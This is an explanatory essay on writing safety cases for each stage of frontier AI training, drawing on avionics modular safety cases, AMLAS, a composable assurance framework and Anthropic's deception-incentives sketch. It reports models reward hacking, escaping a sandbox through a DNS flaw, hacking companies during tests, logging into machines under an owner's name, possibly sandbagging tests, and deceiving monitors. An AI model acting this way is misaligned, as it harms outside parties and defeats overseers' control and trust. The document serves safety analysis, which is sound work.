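# Safety cases for pretraining and the training pipeline: arguing each stage of AI development separately, and what that costs

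## What a safety case is and how a frontier model is built

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated context. Companies in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail write them, and a regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence. Since about 2024, researchers and AI companies have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most early proposals addressed only the decision whether to release a finished model. By the end of 2026, some developers were also asking for arguments about single stages of building a model, such as one training run, and it is not obvious how these arguments fit together.

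Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once assured safety by following product design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of a whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and describes how safety cases replaced the rules. Under this approach, a system is presumed unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

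### The parts of a case

A safety case makes one top-level claim, for instance that a model does not pose unacceptable risk. It divides this claim into sub-claims which, if all true, make the top claim true. The sub-claims rest on evidence such as test results, expert judgements and records of how the work went. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence, the sub-claims and the top claim, and ordinary safety reports tend to lack it. Good test results are not a safety case without an argument for why they are enough.

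Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model. The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, meaning that its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year. The sub-claims are that the model stays below certain red lines, which are set levels of dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes expert advice on where to set the red lines, the results of capability tests, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the model misbehave) and a forecast of how much better the model could get after release.

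The stated context, which Buhl and colleagues call the scope, sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. In the sketch, it covers a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use over the internet, while an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The case leaves a margin for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case. The sketch is only an illustration, not a claim that a case like it would be sound.

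A reviewer, ideally someone independent of the developer, then checks whether the sub-claims imply the top claim and whether the evidence supports the sub-claims. For example, testers' failure to get weapon-making instructions out of a model supports the sub-claim "the model cannot give such instructions" only if there is reason to think the testers drew out everything the model can do. Finally, the case goes to the decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. Critics say that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly believe that they do, but this belief is weak evidence.

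*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls around it would prevent one, the model is trustworthy and would not cause one even if it could, or other AI systems have verified that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to argue inability. Inability gets harder to argue as models improve, and an argument from trustworthiness will usually have to address how the model was trained.

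Writers differ on which decision a safety case should inform. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Clymer and colleagues have in mind decisions about whether to train a model as well as whether to deploy it. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example but add that a case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. Their sketch of a safety case, though, includes the training process only as a line of description under the scope. To argue about each stage of training separately, a developer has to expand that line into a series of claims.

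### The pipeline

The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous quantity of text and other data, a great deal of computing power, and a neural network whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) start out random. The training software repeatedly shows the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. The resulting base model can continue almost any text and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing bad requests. A network in pretraining is only predicting text, so it has little opportunity to do anything harmful itself. The dangers are that someone steals the weights, or that the data leaves the model with knowledge or tendencies that every later stage inherits.

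Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses. The software adjusts the weights in the same way as before, now so that the model imitates the responses. The resulting model behaves like an assistant. If the examples are poor or cover too narrow a range of situations, the model may learn to sound like a safe assistant without behaving like one in other situations.

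Reinforcement learning starts with the fine-tuned model, a set of tasks, and a grader. The model attempts the tasks, and the grader scores each attempt. The grader might be a program that checks whether code runs, or a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The software then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting model is better at whatever the grader rewarded, which may differ from what the developer wanted. The standard name for this problem is reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to a high reward without achieving the intended outcome.

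Models in this stage often have tools and can run code, so they can do damage during training. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家.

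Evaluation runs a set of tests on a version of the model to produce evidence, without changing the weights. It is listed as one stage for convenience, but in practice it recurs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds that company policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. An evaluation can give a wrong answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model so capable that its developers cannot rule out that it would deliberately underperform in capability tests. The test itself can also do harm, as happened repeatedly in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents: Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations;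 Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability; and a misconfigured test let Meta's Muse reach the internet and hack another company.

Next, the developer's own employees start using the model for practical work, some of it on the next generation of models. Internal deployment also gives the model more access. At OpenAI, employees can let a model reach the wider internet and the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, IT之家 reports. This use gives the developer experience with the model that tests can't provide. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the evaluations before deployment had missed, and the company paused access.

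Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, logged into other machines under its owner's name, and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines. The replay is decent evidence that the monitors now catch failures OpenAI had already seen. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar failure, like the one that caused the original trouble.

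At release, outsiders get access to the model, with whatever safeguards the developer has built around it. Most of the large American developers sell access and keep the weights, so they can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* (2025) points out that users can easily remove the guardrails from such a model and that nobody can recall it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, still circulates widely, although its distributors withdrew it after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material.

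Six stages is a convenient number, but companies divide the process differently. OpenAI uses three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and includes all training and testing in the first.

### Two kinds of claim, and what joins the stages

Calling a stage "safe" can mean that carrying it out will not itself cause harm (a claim about the run), or that the resulting model has or lacks some property that later stages rely on (a claim about the model).

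| Stage | Claim about the run | Claim about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Nobody will steal the weights during the run. | The base model lacks the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon. |
| Reinforcement learning | No agent in training can get from its test environment to the internet. | The trained model does not cheat when it meets a task that it can game. |

Either claim can be true while the other is false. A perfectly contained training run can produce a model that cheats, and a model that once broke out of its test environment may become a well-behaved product after more training. Developers sometimes act on both claims at once. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed a pretraining run late in 2026 partly to protect its weights better, which concerns the run, and partly to improve its pretraining data for alignment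 (making models behave as intended), which concerns the model.

Claims about the training run and claims about the model also rely on different evidence, which becomes available at different times. A developer can test much of a claim about the run in advance, by attacking its own servers or having existing models try to break out of the training environment. A claim about the model can only be a forecast before training starts, because the model does not exist yet. A safety case written before a run will therefore tend to be better supported on containment than on what the run will produce.

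Some claims are hard to assign to either kind. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces four claims that Apollo Research is to assess as one of four outside evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is about the run. The claims that strong tests do not elicit subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable are about the model. The fourth claim, that training did not incentivise subversion, describes the training process but matters mainly as a reason to believe something about the resulting model.

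Detectable reasoning also shows how one stage can depend on another. Monitors at OpenAI read what a model writes while it works through a problem, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model which spells out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one which leaves it out. An argument that internal deployment is safe because monitors will catch bad behaviour therefore depends on training having left the model's reasoning legible. This is an interface assumption, which is something the argument for one stage assumes about another. If a change to reinforcement learning made the written reasoning less informative, the case for internal deployment would weaken, even though internal deployment itself had not changed. Engineers in older industries write such dependencies down as formal contracts between components.

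Interface assumptions can also be about later stages. Someone who argues that a base model is safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge is assuming that no later stage will put that knowledge back.

A gate is a review that work must pass before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI now requires one between each of its three stages. Gates are a natural point to check interface assumptions, since the people who finished one stage and the people about to start the next both have a reason to attend. Reviewers can still miss these assumptions if they look only at the stage under review.

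### Why release came to seem too late

The best-known argument for looking earlier is METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025. At the time, company policies and outside evaluators concentrated on tests before release. METR observed that this suits products such as cars and toys, which mostly endanger their buyers, but that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. METR warned that thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. This last danger could arise during training. A test just before release comes too late for any of these. METR argued that society already expects strict security from researchers who study dangerous pathogens, long before anyone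 puts their work to use.

The most important step in the argument about training may be in a footnote. If a company stops selling access to a model, or stops using it internally, the risk from that activity stops too. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, even if the company never runs the model again. The decision to train is therefore harder to reverse than the decision to release, so an argument about theft has to be ready before the training run begins.

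METR asked for earlier tests and better forecasts of capability, stronger security and monitoring, and more disclosure, but not for a safety case at each stage. It still considered testing before release necessary. In January 2025 its scenarios were mostly conjecture. One of them was documented in 2026, since every 2026 incident on KTVU's list involves either AI agents acting against outside systems or a model that its developer held back for fear of unauthorised behaviour. These incidents add no evidence about stolen weights or scheming employees, so METR's argument about those risks is about as well supported as it was.

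Company rules moved unevenly in the same direction. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* held back the release of a model with "High" capability until the company had sufficiently reduced the risks, but required safeguards during development only at the more extreme "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covered externally deployed models and, only in some cases, internal ones. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under those guidelines, a colleague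 writes a dissent against each case and every senior reviewer holds a veto. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks before they begin training or internal deployment.

It is still an open question whether each stage should have its own safety case. Buhl and colleagues recommend a single living case, which the developer starts during design, builds up through pretraining and fine-tuning, and keeps updating after release. Separate cases have practical advantages. Each is shorter, the people who know a stage best can write and challenge its case, and an unfavorable result can stop the work before the next stage begins. But the whole process can exceed a risk threshold that every stage meets. If six stages each kept their risk just under one in ten million a year, the total could be nearly six in ten million. Six stages also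 make fifteen pairs, and any pair may rely on an assumption about the interface between them that neither team has examined.

Arguing each stage separately raises two questions. The first is whether the whole process is safe if every stage has a sound safety case. It might not be, because some harm could arise only from the way the stages combine, and no stage's case would cover it. The second is whether the division makes the whole process easier to judge, because each stage is small enough to examine properly, or harder, because nobody is responsible for checking how the stages fit together.

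## Modular safety cases for aircraft and machine-learning software

Avionics engineers had to join separate safety arguments long before AI developers did. In older aircraft, each function typically had its own computer. In a newer design, Integrated Modular Avionics, many applications share a set of processors, and engineers can add an application, replace a processor or move work between processors. The traditional safety case described one fixed configuration, so any such change could mean reassessing the entire case. Justifying every possible configuration in advance was far too expensive for all but the smallest systems.

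*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001, University of York) proposed dividing an aircraft's safety case along the same lines as its hardware and software. Each part would have its own module of argument with a clearly stated boundary, and after a change, engineers would re-argue only the affected modules. An AI developer who argues each training stage separately likewise hopes to adopt a new reinforcement-learning method without reopening the argument about pretraining.

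### Modules and contracts

Kelly worked with Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) now defines the notation. A goal is a claim, such as "System X is acceptably safe". A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, for instance by taking each function of the system in turn. Solutions are pieces of evidence, and context records the conditions under which a claim holds. Engineers had mostly used GSN for arguments they could define in one place. Kelly added a symbol for a module and another for an "away goal", a claim that one module uses and a different module supports.

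A module's interface lists the claims the module establishes, the evidence and context it uses, the claims it needs other modules to support, and any references to particular items elsewhere. Kelly compares this with the rely-guarantee method in software engineering, in which a programmer specifies what a piece of code will do if its surroundings behave in a stated way. For example, a software module might guarantee that a control function is safe provided that its input sensors are reliable. The software team cannot establish that the sensors are reliable, so the interface lists this as an open need, called an interface assumption, which other teams can find and a hardware module has to meet.

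To join two modules, engineers look for claims that one module needs and the other establishes. Where they find a match, they check that the two modules' evidence and context are consistent. They also check that every cross-reference leads to something that exists. They then write a contract that lists the modules involved, the claims they matched, and the context and evidence they judged consistent. If someone later rewrites one module, the contract shows what the new version must still guarantee.

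Checking that the modules' assumptions are consistent is the hard part. If one module assumes that the equipment operates between 10 and 20°C and another assumes between 20 and 30°C, each argument may be sound, but together they cover only exactly 20°C. Kelly wanted the interface to show every piece of context, however deep in the argument it appears, because a hidden assumption can destroy a system. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software relied on a limit on horizontal speed that Ariane 4 never exceeded. Ariane 5 exceeded it on its first flight in 1996, the guidance system shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

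An industry group tried the contracts on an aircraft system, with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, report that engineers found Kelly's contract tables difficult to use. A table could record that one claim met another module's need, but had no room to explain why. It was also separate from the diagrams, so readers of the argument could not see the links. The group replaced each table with a small GSN argument that gives the reasoning behind the match.

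In a simplified example from Fenn and colleagues, the applications module needed a claim that the computing architecture prevents undesired communication between applications. The architecture module contained a claim about partitioning, which means isolating applications from one another. The two claims seemed to match, but a context note lower down in the architecture module limited the argument to two partitions, p and q. The contract had to include that limit, or readers would have believed that the argument covered every partition.

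Fenn and colleagues found that teams writing modules independently will practically never produce contexts that match directly, because one team may rely on concepts that the other has no reason to know about. They settled for a weaker test, which requires that the contexts can hold at the same time and that the supporting claim is good enough within the context of the claim that needs it. Even this was hard to show, and they left it for further work. They give no figures for how much repeated argument the modules avoided, so the trial is better evidence that contracts are hard to write than that they help.

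### How far a change spreads

Kelly illustrates the saving with a small safety case that has four modules: a top-level argument, one argument each for applications A and B, and an argument about how A and B interact.

| Change | Modules that engineers must revisit |
|---|---|
| A new version of application A keeps all its old obligations. | Application A only |
| A new version of application A interacts with B differently. | Application A and the interactions. B stays as it was if the interaction module can still give it the same assurances. |
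| A new memory system lets applications affect each other in new ways. | The interactions, probably A and B, and possibly the top-level argument |

Engineers can keep more changes local by writing the interfaces carefully. A module's interface should specify the required outcome, such as separate memory for each application, without prescribing the mechanism, so that a new mechanism does not break the contract. It should state the minimum the module can accept, since other modules can exceed a minimum more easily than meet an ambitious target. It should also not assume a narrower context than the module needs.

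None of this helps much when the shared infrastructure changes. In avionics, Kelly hoped to argue once that the infrastructure keeps applications from interfering with each other, and then to reuse that argument for every new combination of applications. A training pipeline has no comparable infrastructure, because every stage alters the same weights. New pretraining data changes the model that all the later stages start from, so it is more like a new memory system than a new version of one application.

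### Leveson's objection

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety is an emergent property of a whole system. It depends on how the parts interact with each other, with their operators and with their surroundings, so examining the parts one at a time cannot establish it. A system can have an accident even when every component meets its specification.

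One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The craft had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, and its software shut off the engines when they gave a signal. Unfolding the legs during the descent could produce a brief false signal. The most probable explanation of the loss is that the software treated this signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the surface. The legs and the software both worked as designed. In a modular safety case, one module could have guaranteed that the legs unfold correctly and another that the engines stop promptly after a touchdown signal, and both guarantees would have been true.

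Kelly had answered a general form of this objection ten years before Leveson's book. He agreed that engineers cannot make a complete safety case just by adding up the arguments for each part, but he thought a modular case could still deal with the behaviour of the whole system. He proposed separate modules for the arguments about combinations of effects and emergent behaviour. An interaction module would cover intended interactions, such as one application sending data to another, and unintended ones, such as one application overwriting another's memory. Some unintended interactions travel through intended connections, as when a faulty processor floods a shared data line and disrupts everything else on it.

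The disagreement is over whether engineers can foresee the interactions that matter. Aircraft designers make this easier by restricting how applications can affect each other, and Kelly admits in a footnote that separate reasoning depends heavily on how well the system keeps its parts apart. With strong partitioning, engineers can check a fairly short list of interactions: shared hardware, shared data, outside control of a program, and hardware failures. The Mars lander's false signal would have belonged in an interaction module, but the method would not have made anyone think of it. I therefore expect Kelly's reply to hold up best where designers have already limited the possible interactions. In AI training, every stage changes the same weights, so most of the difficult argument would end up in the interaction module.

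### The Nimrod accident

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The danger came from the interaction between two systems. A cross-feed duct carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut an engine down and restart it in flight. The duct ran close to fuel pipes, according to a summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* cites the Board of Inquiry's finding that fuel ignited on an exposed part of the duct.

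This looks like the kind of accident Leveson describes, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, did not blame it on a safety case that treated fuel and hot air separately. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined 30 years of the aircraft's history. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he named the factors that led to the loss. The design and later modifications had put fuel within reach of pipes at 400 degrees, and people had grown used to fuel leaks. The RAF was flying an ageing fleet harder, while the Ministry of Defence was going through reorganisation and budget cuts. The Nimrod's safety case should have identified the danger but did not.

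The ministry had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturer, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing it, and few of them knew it existed. When officials signed it off, forty percent of the risks were still open or lacked proper mitigation. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started. Haddon-Cave does not list modularity among the causes.

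The safety case even listed the fatal hazard. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's executive summary, identifies it as hazard H73, left "Open" and "Unclassified". A contract between a fuel module and a hot-air module might have made the gap easier to notice, but a competent review of the existing list would have done so too. The accident supports Leveson's point that danger arises between parts, but it isn't evidence that dividing a safety case makes people overlook such danger.

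Haddon-Cave recommended a single, concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, written with help from its operators and maintained for as long as the aircraft flew. He was objecting to long documents that nobody owned or used, and a modular case with a clear owner could meet that objection. He was also wary of GSN, having seen diagrams several yards long. He warned that complexity gives false comfort and that a diagram with "the system is safe" at the top invites people to argue towards that answer. Kelly shared the concern, and his list of ways that safety cases go wrong includes readers being dazzled by an elaborate diagram.

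### AMLAS: arguing each stage of building a component

York researchers later applied GSN to machine learning. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes their 2021 method for components such as a self-driving car's camera-based pedestrian detector. The method has six stages, each with a template for the argument that engineers should make.

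The first stage, safety assurance scoping, starts from the hazards that engineers have found in the car as a whole. They describe the car, the roads it will use and the detector's role, then decide which of the car's safety requirements the detector has to meet. For example, the detector might have to find a pedestrian at a crossing early enough for the car to stop. The argument at this stage sets up the top claim, that the detector meets its requirements in this environment. The next stage uses those requirements and the description of the environment, and relies on the assumption that the analysis of the whole car found the right hazards.

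In the requirements stage, engineers translate "early enough to stop" into terms that a machine-learning team can test. They might specify how many video frames in a row the detector may miss a pedestrian, how accurately it must locate the person, and in what light and weather it must work. They argue that any detector that meets these specifications will also meet the car-level requirement. If they allow too many missed frames, the car will brake too late even if every later stage succeeds.

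In the data management stage, engineers turn the specifications into requirements for data. The images must be relevant to the roads in question, cover the full range of conditions, have accurate labels, and be suitably balanced. Engineers argue that the data sets meet these requirements and justify any shortfall. The stage produces three sets: development data for training, internal test data for checking progress, and verification data withheld from the developers.

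During model learning, the team chooses a type of model, trains it and adjusts it until it satisfies the specifications on the internal test data. The argument covers both this result and the team's choices. The team then passes on the finished model and a log of its development. The internal tests are weak evidence on their own, because repeatedly adjusting a model to do well on a test set partly fits the model to that set.

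Model verification addresses this weakness. People sufficiently independent of the developers test the detector on the verification data, and they may also use mathematical methods to prove that certain errors cannot occur. They argue that the model meets its specifications on inputs that were not used during development. If the model fails, the work returns to an earlier stage. For example, the data team may have to collect more night-time images.

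At the deployment stage, engineers install the detector in the car and argue that the car-level requirements hold with it in place. Real cameras may produce images that differ from those in the data sets, and the rest of the car has to handle the detector's errors. Engineers therefore run the integrated system through realistic scenarios and plan how to notice errors, or conditions outside the assumed environment, once the car is on the road. The argument becomes part of the safety case for the whole car.

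AMLAS specifies what each stage produces and what the next stage assumes about it, which is more than most AI developers' safety documents do. But two of its assumptions don't hold for a frontier model. It starts from the requirements of a known system, whereas a base model may end up in thousands of products, most of which nobody has thought of yet. It also treats the model as finished after the learning stage, so the weights that are verified are the weights that are deployed. A frontier developer trains the base model several more times, and may have tested it before any of that further training.

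York's guidance for whole systems, SACE, partly answers Leveson. It has eight stages and sits above AMLAS, so that engineers consider the system together with its environment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. York researchers have since proposed the BIG argument, a whole-system template for AI more generally.

### The Composable Assurance Framework

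Kelly and the AMLAS team expected people to write and check the arguments. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI-26 proceedings), Zhao proposes that software do much of this work. The framework is meant for companies that update their AI products weekly or even daily, too often for a review board to read a new safety case each time.

Its basic unit is the Formal Safety Assertion, a record that attaches one safety claim to one file, such as a data set or a trained model. Zhao writes it as six items:

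FSA(A) = (P, D, M, v, E, C)

Here A is the file, P is a standard name for the property, D describes the property in ordinary language, M is the metric, and v is the measured value. E is the evidence, which includes a link to the test logs and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters it. C is the context. In Zhao's example, an image classifier has a robustness value of 0.85, meaning it still classifies 85% of images correctly when an attack program makes small changes to them. The context records the network type, data set and software version.

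The Composition Calculus is a set of three rules for deriving new assertions from old ones. When a process turns one file into another, propagation uses a function chosen for that process to convert an assertion about the first file into one about the second. Aggregation combines assertions about several parts into an assertion about the product they go into. Dependency makes one assertion about a file conditional on others. For example, a chatbot counts as truthful only if its data are accurate and its search component finds the right documents. The assertions form a graph that software can check against the company's safety policy before each release.

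The reliability of the calculus depends on the functions its users choose. For two models that vote on an answer, with robustness of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests taking the lower value and calls this conservative, but it may not be. Suppose the combined system answers only when both models agree. The first model is wrong on 20% of the images and the second on 40%, and if these are different images, both models are right on only 40%. An engineer has to know how the errors overlap to know that 0.6 is a safe estimate, and neither assertion contains that information.

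### A worked example

Zhao's case study concerns a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. The collection starts with 8,000 documents and has a factual accuracy of 0.95. The developers add 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 0.80. The rule for this update takes an average weighted by the number of documents:

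(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / (8,000 + 2,000) = (7,600 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.92

If the original figures are correct and the two sets do not overlap, about 9,200 of the 10,000 documents are accurate, and nobody needs to check the collection again. This figure is a weaker guide to the accuracy users will experience, because new documents are often about new subjects, which users may ask about more. If half of the retrieved passages came from the new documents, the average accuracy of those passages would be (0.95 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.875. A policy that required 0.90 would approve the collection, which is 0.92 accurate overall, even though the retrieved passages fell below the threshold.

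Next, the developers train the search component on the enlarged collection. Software reads the training log and confirms that the error on held-out data stayed below 0.05 for the last ten passes through the training data, finishing at 0.042. It then issues an assertion that training converged. Under a dependency rule, no claim about the component's performance is valid without this assertion. The rule prevents a broken training run from being accepted because of one good test score, but it does not catch a run that converged on the wrong behaviour.

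In the last part of the case study, after release, automated checks on a sample of 1,000 answers show that the rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%, probably because users now ask about subjects that the documents cover poorly. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the software alerts an engineer. It also restores the previous version of the chatbot, because the rate is above 4%. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the alert is well founded and the rollback somewhat less so. If users' questions have changed, the rollback may not help, because the older version could do just as badly, and Zhao does not include a test of it.

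Zhao offers the case study as a proof of concept, with illustrative numbers. In the abstract, Zhao promises to show the framework blocking a deployment that breaks the policy, but the walkthrough ends with the alert and rollback of a system already in use. The case study does not compare the framework with an ordinary development process or count the failures each would catch. It usefully shows how the records fit together, but not that they make a chatbot safer.

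### What survives a training step

The weighted average worked because merging two collections leaves the documents themselves unchanged. Training is different, as Zhao recognises in an example about privacy. A developer may assert that a data set contains no personal information, but a model trained on it might still have memorised sensitive details that the developer's check missed. Zhao's propagation rule therefore replaces the yes-or-no claim with a new property, resistance to memorisation, scored from 0 to 1. The developer measures it by attacking the trained model to see whether it reveals what was in its training data. The rule specifies which test to run, but the developer cannot use it to predict the result.

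| Property | What the records can carry past training | What someone has to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the documents | The value of 0.92, as a fact about the documents | How often the chatbot's answers are correct |
| No personal information in the data | A record that the data passed the check | How well the trained model resists attacks on its memory |
| Soundness of the training run | Nothing, since the evidence does not exist before the run | Whether the error settled below the threshold |
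| Robustness of a model to attack | A record of how the earlier version performed | How the new version performs under the same attack |

The last row is my extension of Zhao's scheme, which has no formula for calculating a model's robustness after further training from its robustness before. Each assertion also includes the model's fingerprint, which changes when fine-tuning changes the weights, so an assertion about the base model does not apply to the fine-tuned one. To carry a claim forward, someone has to supply a reason to believe that this particular training step preserves the property.

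Context is a weakness here, as it was for Kelly's contracts. Each assertion lists the conditions under which it holds, but the calculus has no general rule for deciding whether the conditions of two assertions are compatible. Software can easily detect that two models use different versions of a program, but it is much harder to detect that a safety test used short conversations while the product runs unattended for days. Zhao suggests that experts sign off on matters that are hard to measure, such as a model's values, and a policy could require their signature before release. The expert would then have to compare the conditions, a task that Fenn and colleagues found very difficult.

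When a file changes, the software follows the graph forward from that file, rechecks everything that depends on it, and reuses stored results for the rest. This automates Kelly's saving, and how much it saves depends on where in the pipeline the change occurs. If a developer changes only the final round of fine-tuning, the assertions about the pretraining data and the base model remain valid, but changing the pretraining data gives every later model new weights, so all the tests on those models must be rerun.

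## Two sketches that argue safety from the training process

A property measured in a base model may not survive fine-tuning. Developers can test again afterwards, but a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Two groups have therefore sketched safety cases that rest partly on the training process. If a developer knows which behaviour a stage of training rewards, it has some reason to expect that behaviour from the resulting model, even in situations that no test covered. Both sketches describe the evidence such an argument would need, most of which does not exist yet.

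### Showing that fine-tuning does not reward deception

The hypothetical model that might deliberately underperform in tests comes from Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024; ASL-4 means AI Safety Level 4). Its developers also cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe. Companies use AI models to monitor other models, grade their tests and give feedback during training. One of the sketches, the incentives analysis, aims only to show that a model doing this work will not undermine it.

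The imaginary developer fine-tunes the model only by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a model of people's preferences (the preference model) as the grader. It skips the long reinforcement-learning runs on programming and mathematics used for its best products, because monitoring does not seem to need those skills and simpler training is easier to analyse.

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, so Anthropic treats the base model as a mixture of personas, some of them deceptive. Anthropic defines strategic deception as an attempt to give a user or the preference model a false belief because of the consequences that belief will have. The danger is that fine-tuning could make a deceptive persona dominant. The argument against this danger has three steps.

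| Stage | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model is not coherently deceptive when it gets monitoring or grading prompts. | None in the sketch. The developer has to show this some other way. |
| RLHF | The training does not reward deception. | An experiment, plus the assumption that written reasoning is at least as powerful as hidden reasoning |
| From training to use | Deception does not become more common in use either. | The assumption that any change making the model more deceptive in use would also show up during training |

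In the experiment, the developer gives the model a scratchpad for reasoning that the preference model never sees. The developer uses prompts and some fine-tuning to get the model to reason deceptively in 10% to 90% of its attempts, so that there are plenty of both deceptive and honest attempts to compare. A weaker model labels each scratchpad as deceptive or honest. The developer then checks that honest attempts receive higher rewards on average, that no cluster of similar deceptive attempts receives higher rewards than honest ones typically do, and that deception becomes rarer as RLHF goes on.

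The check on clusters matters because an average can hide a successful kind of lie. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts are honest and score 0.6, 35 are clumsy lies that score 0.4, and five are skilful lies that score 0.9. The deceptive attempts average about 0.46, so deception seems to score worse than honesty, yet training would make the skilful lies more common.

Anthropic lists serious gaps that would remain even if all the results were good. The scratchpad may not reflect the model's reasoning, and training the model to deceive at a set rate could make the scratchpad less faithful. RLHF might also make the model rely more on planning, which could turn into scheming in situations unlike those in training, even if training never rewarded deception.

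Another gap is that a base model that deceives 1% of the time could keep doing so if RLHF neither rewards nor punishes it. Anthropic suggests that this may be acceptable in a grader, since it could change a test's results by at most 1%. That is reasonable for an average score but much less so for a monitor, because if attacks make up less than 1% of what the monitor reads, one that is deceptive 1% of the time could miss all of them.

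### What the incentives argument needs from the base model

The argument about RLHF makes three interface assumptions about the base model: it is not already coherently deceptive on the relevant prompts, it tries a wide enough range of behaviour for the experiment to measure how much reward each kind receives, and its scratchpad is informative.

If the first assumption is false, the base model could already deceive people when it monitors other models but behave honestly elsewhere. The experiment could still succeed, and the claims about RLHF and generalisation could both be true: RLHF might not reward deception, and deception might become no more common in use. But the conclusion would be false, because the model would have been deceptive from the start. A reviewer who examined only the RLHF stage would find nothing wrong. If the model also hid its deception during the experiment, the claim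 about RLHF would lose its support, and the results of every test that the model graded would be in doubt.

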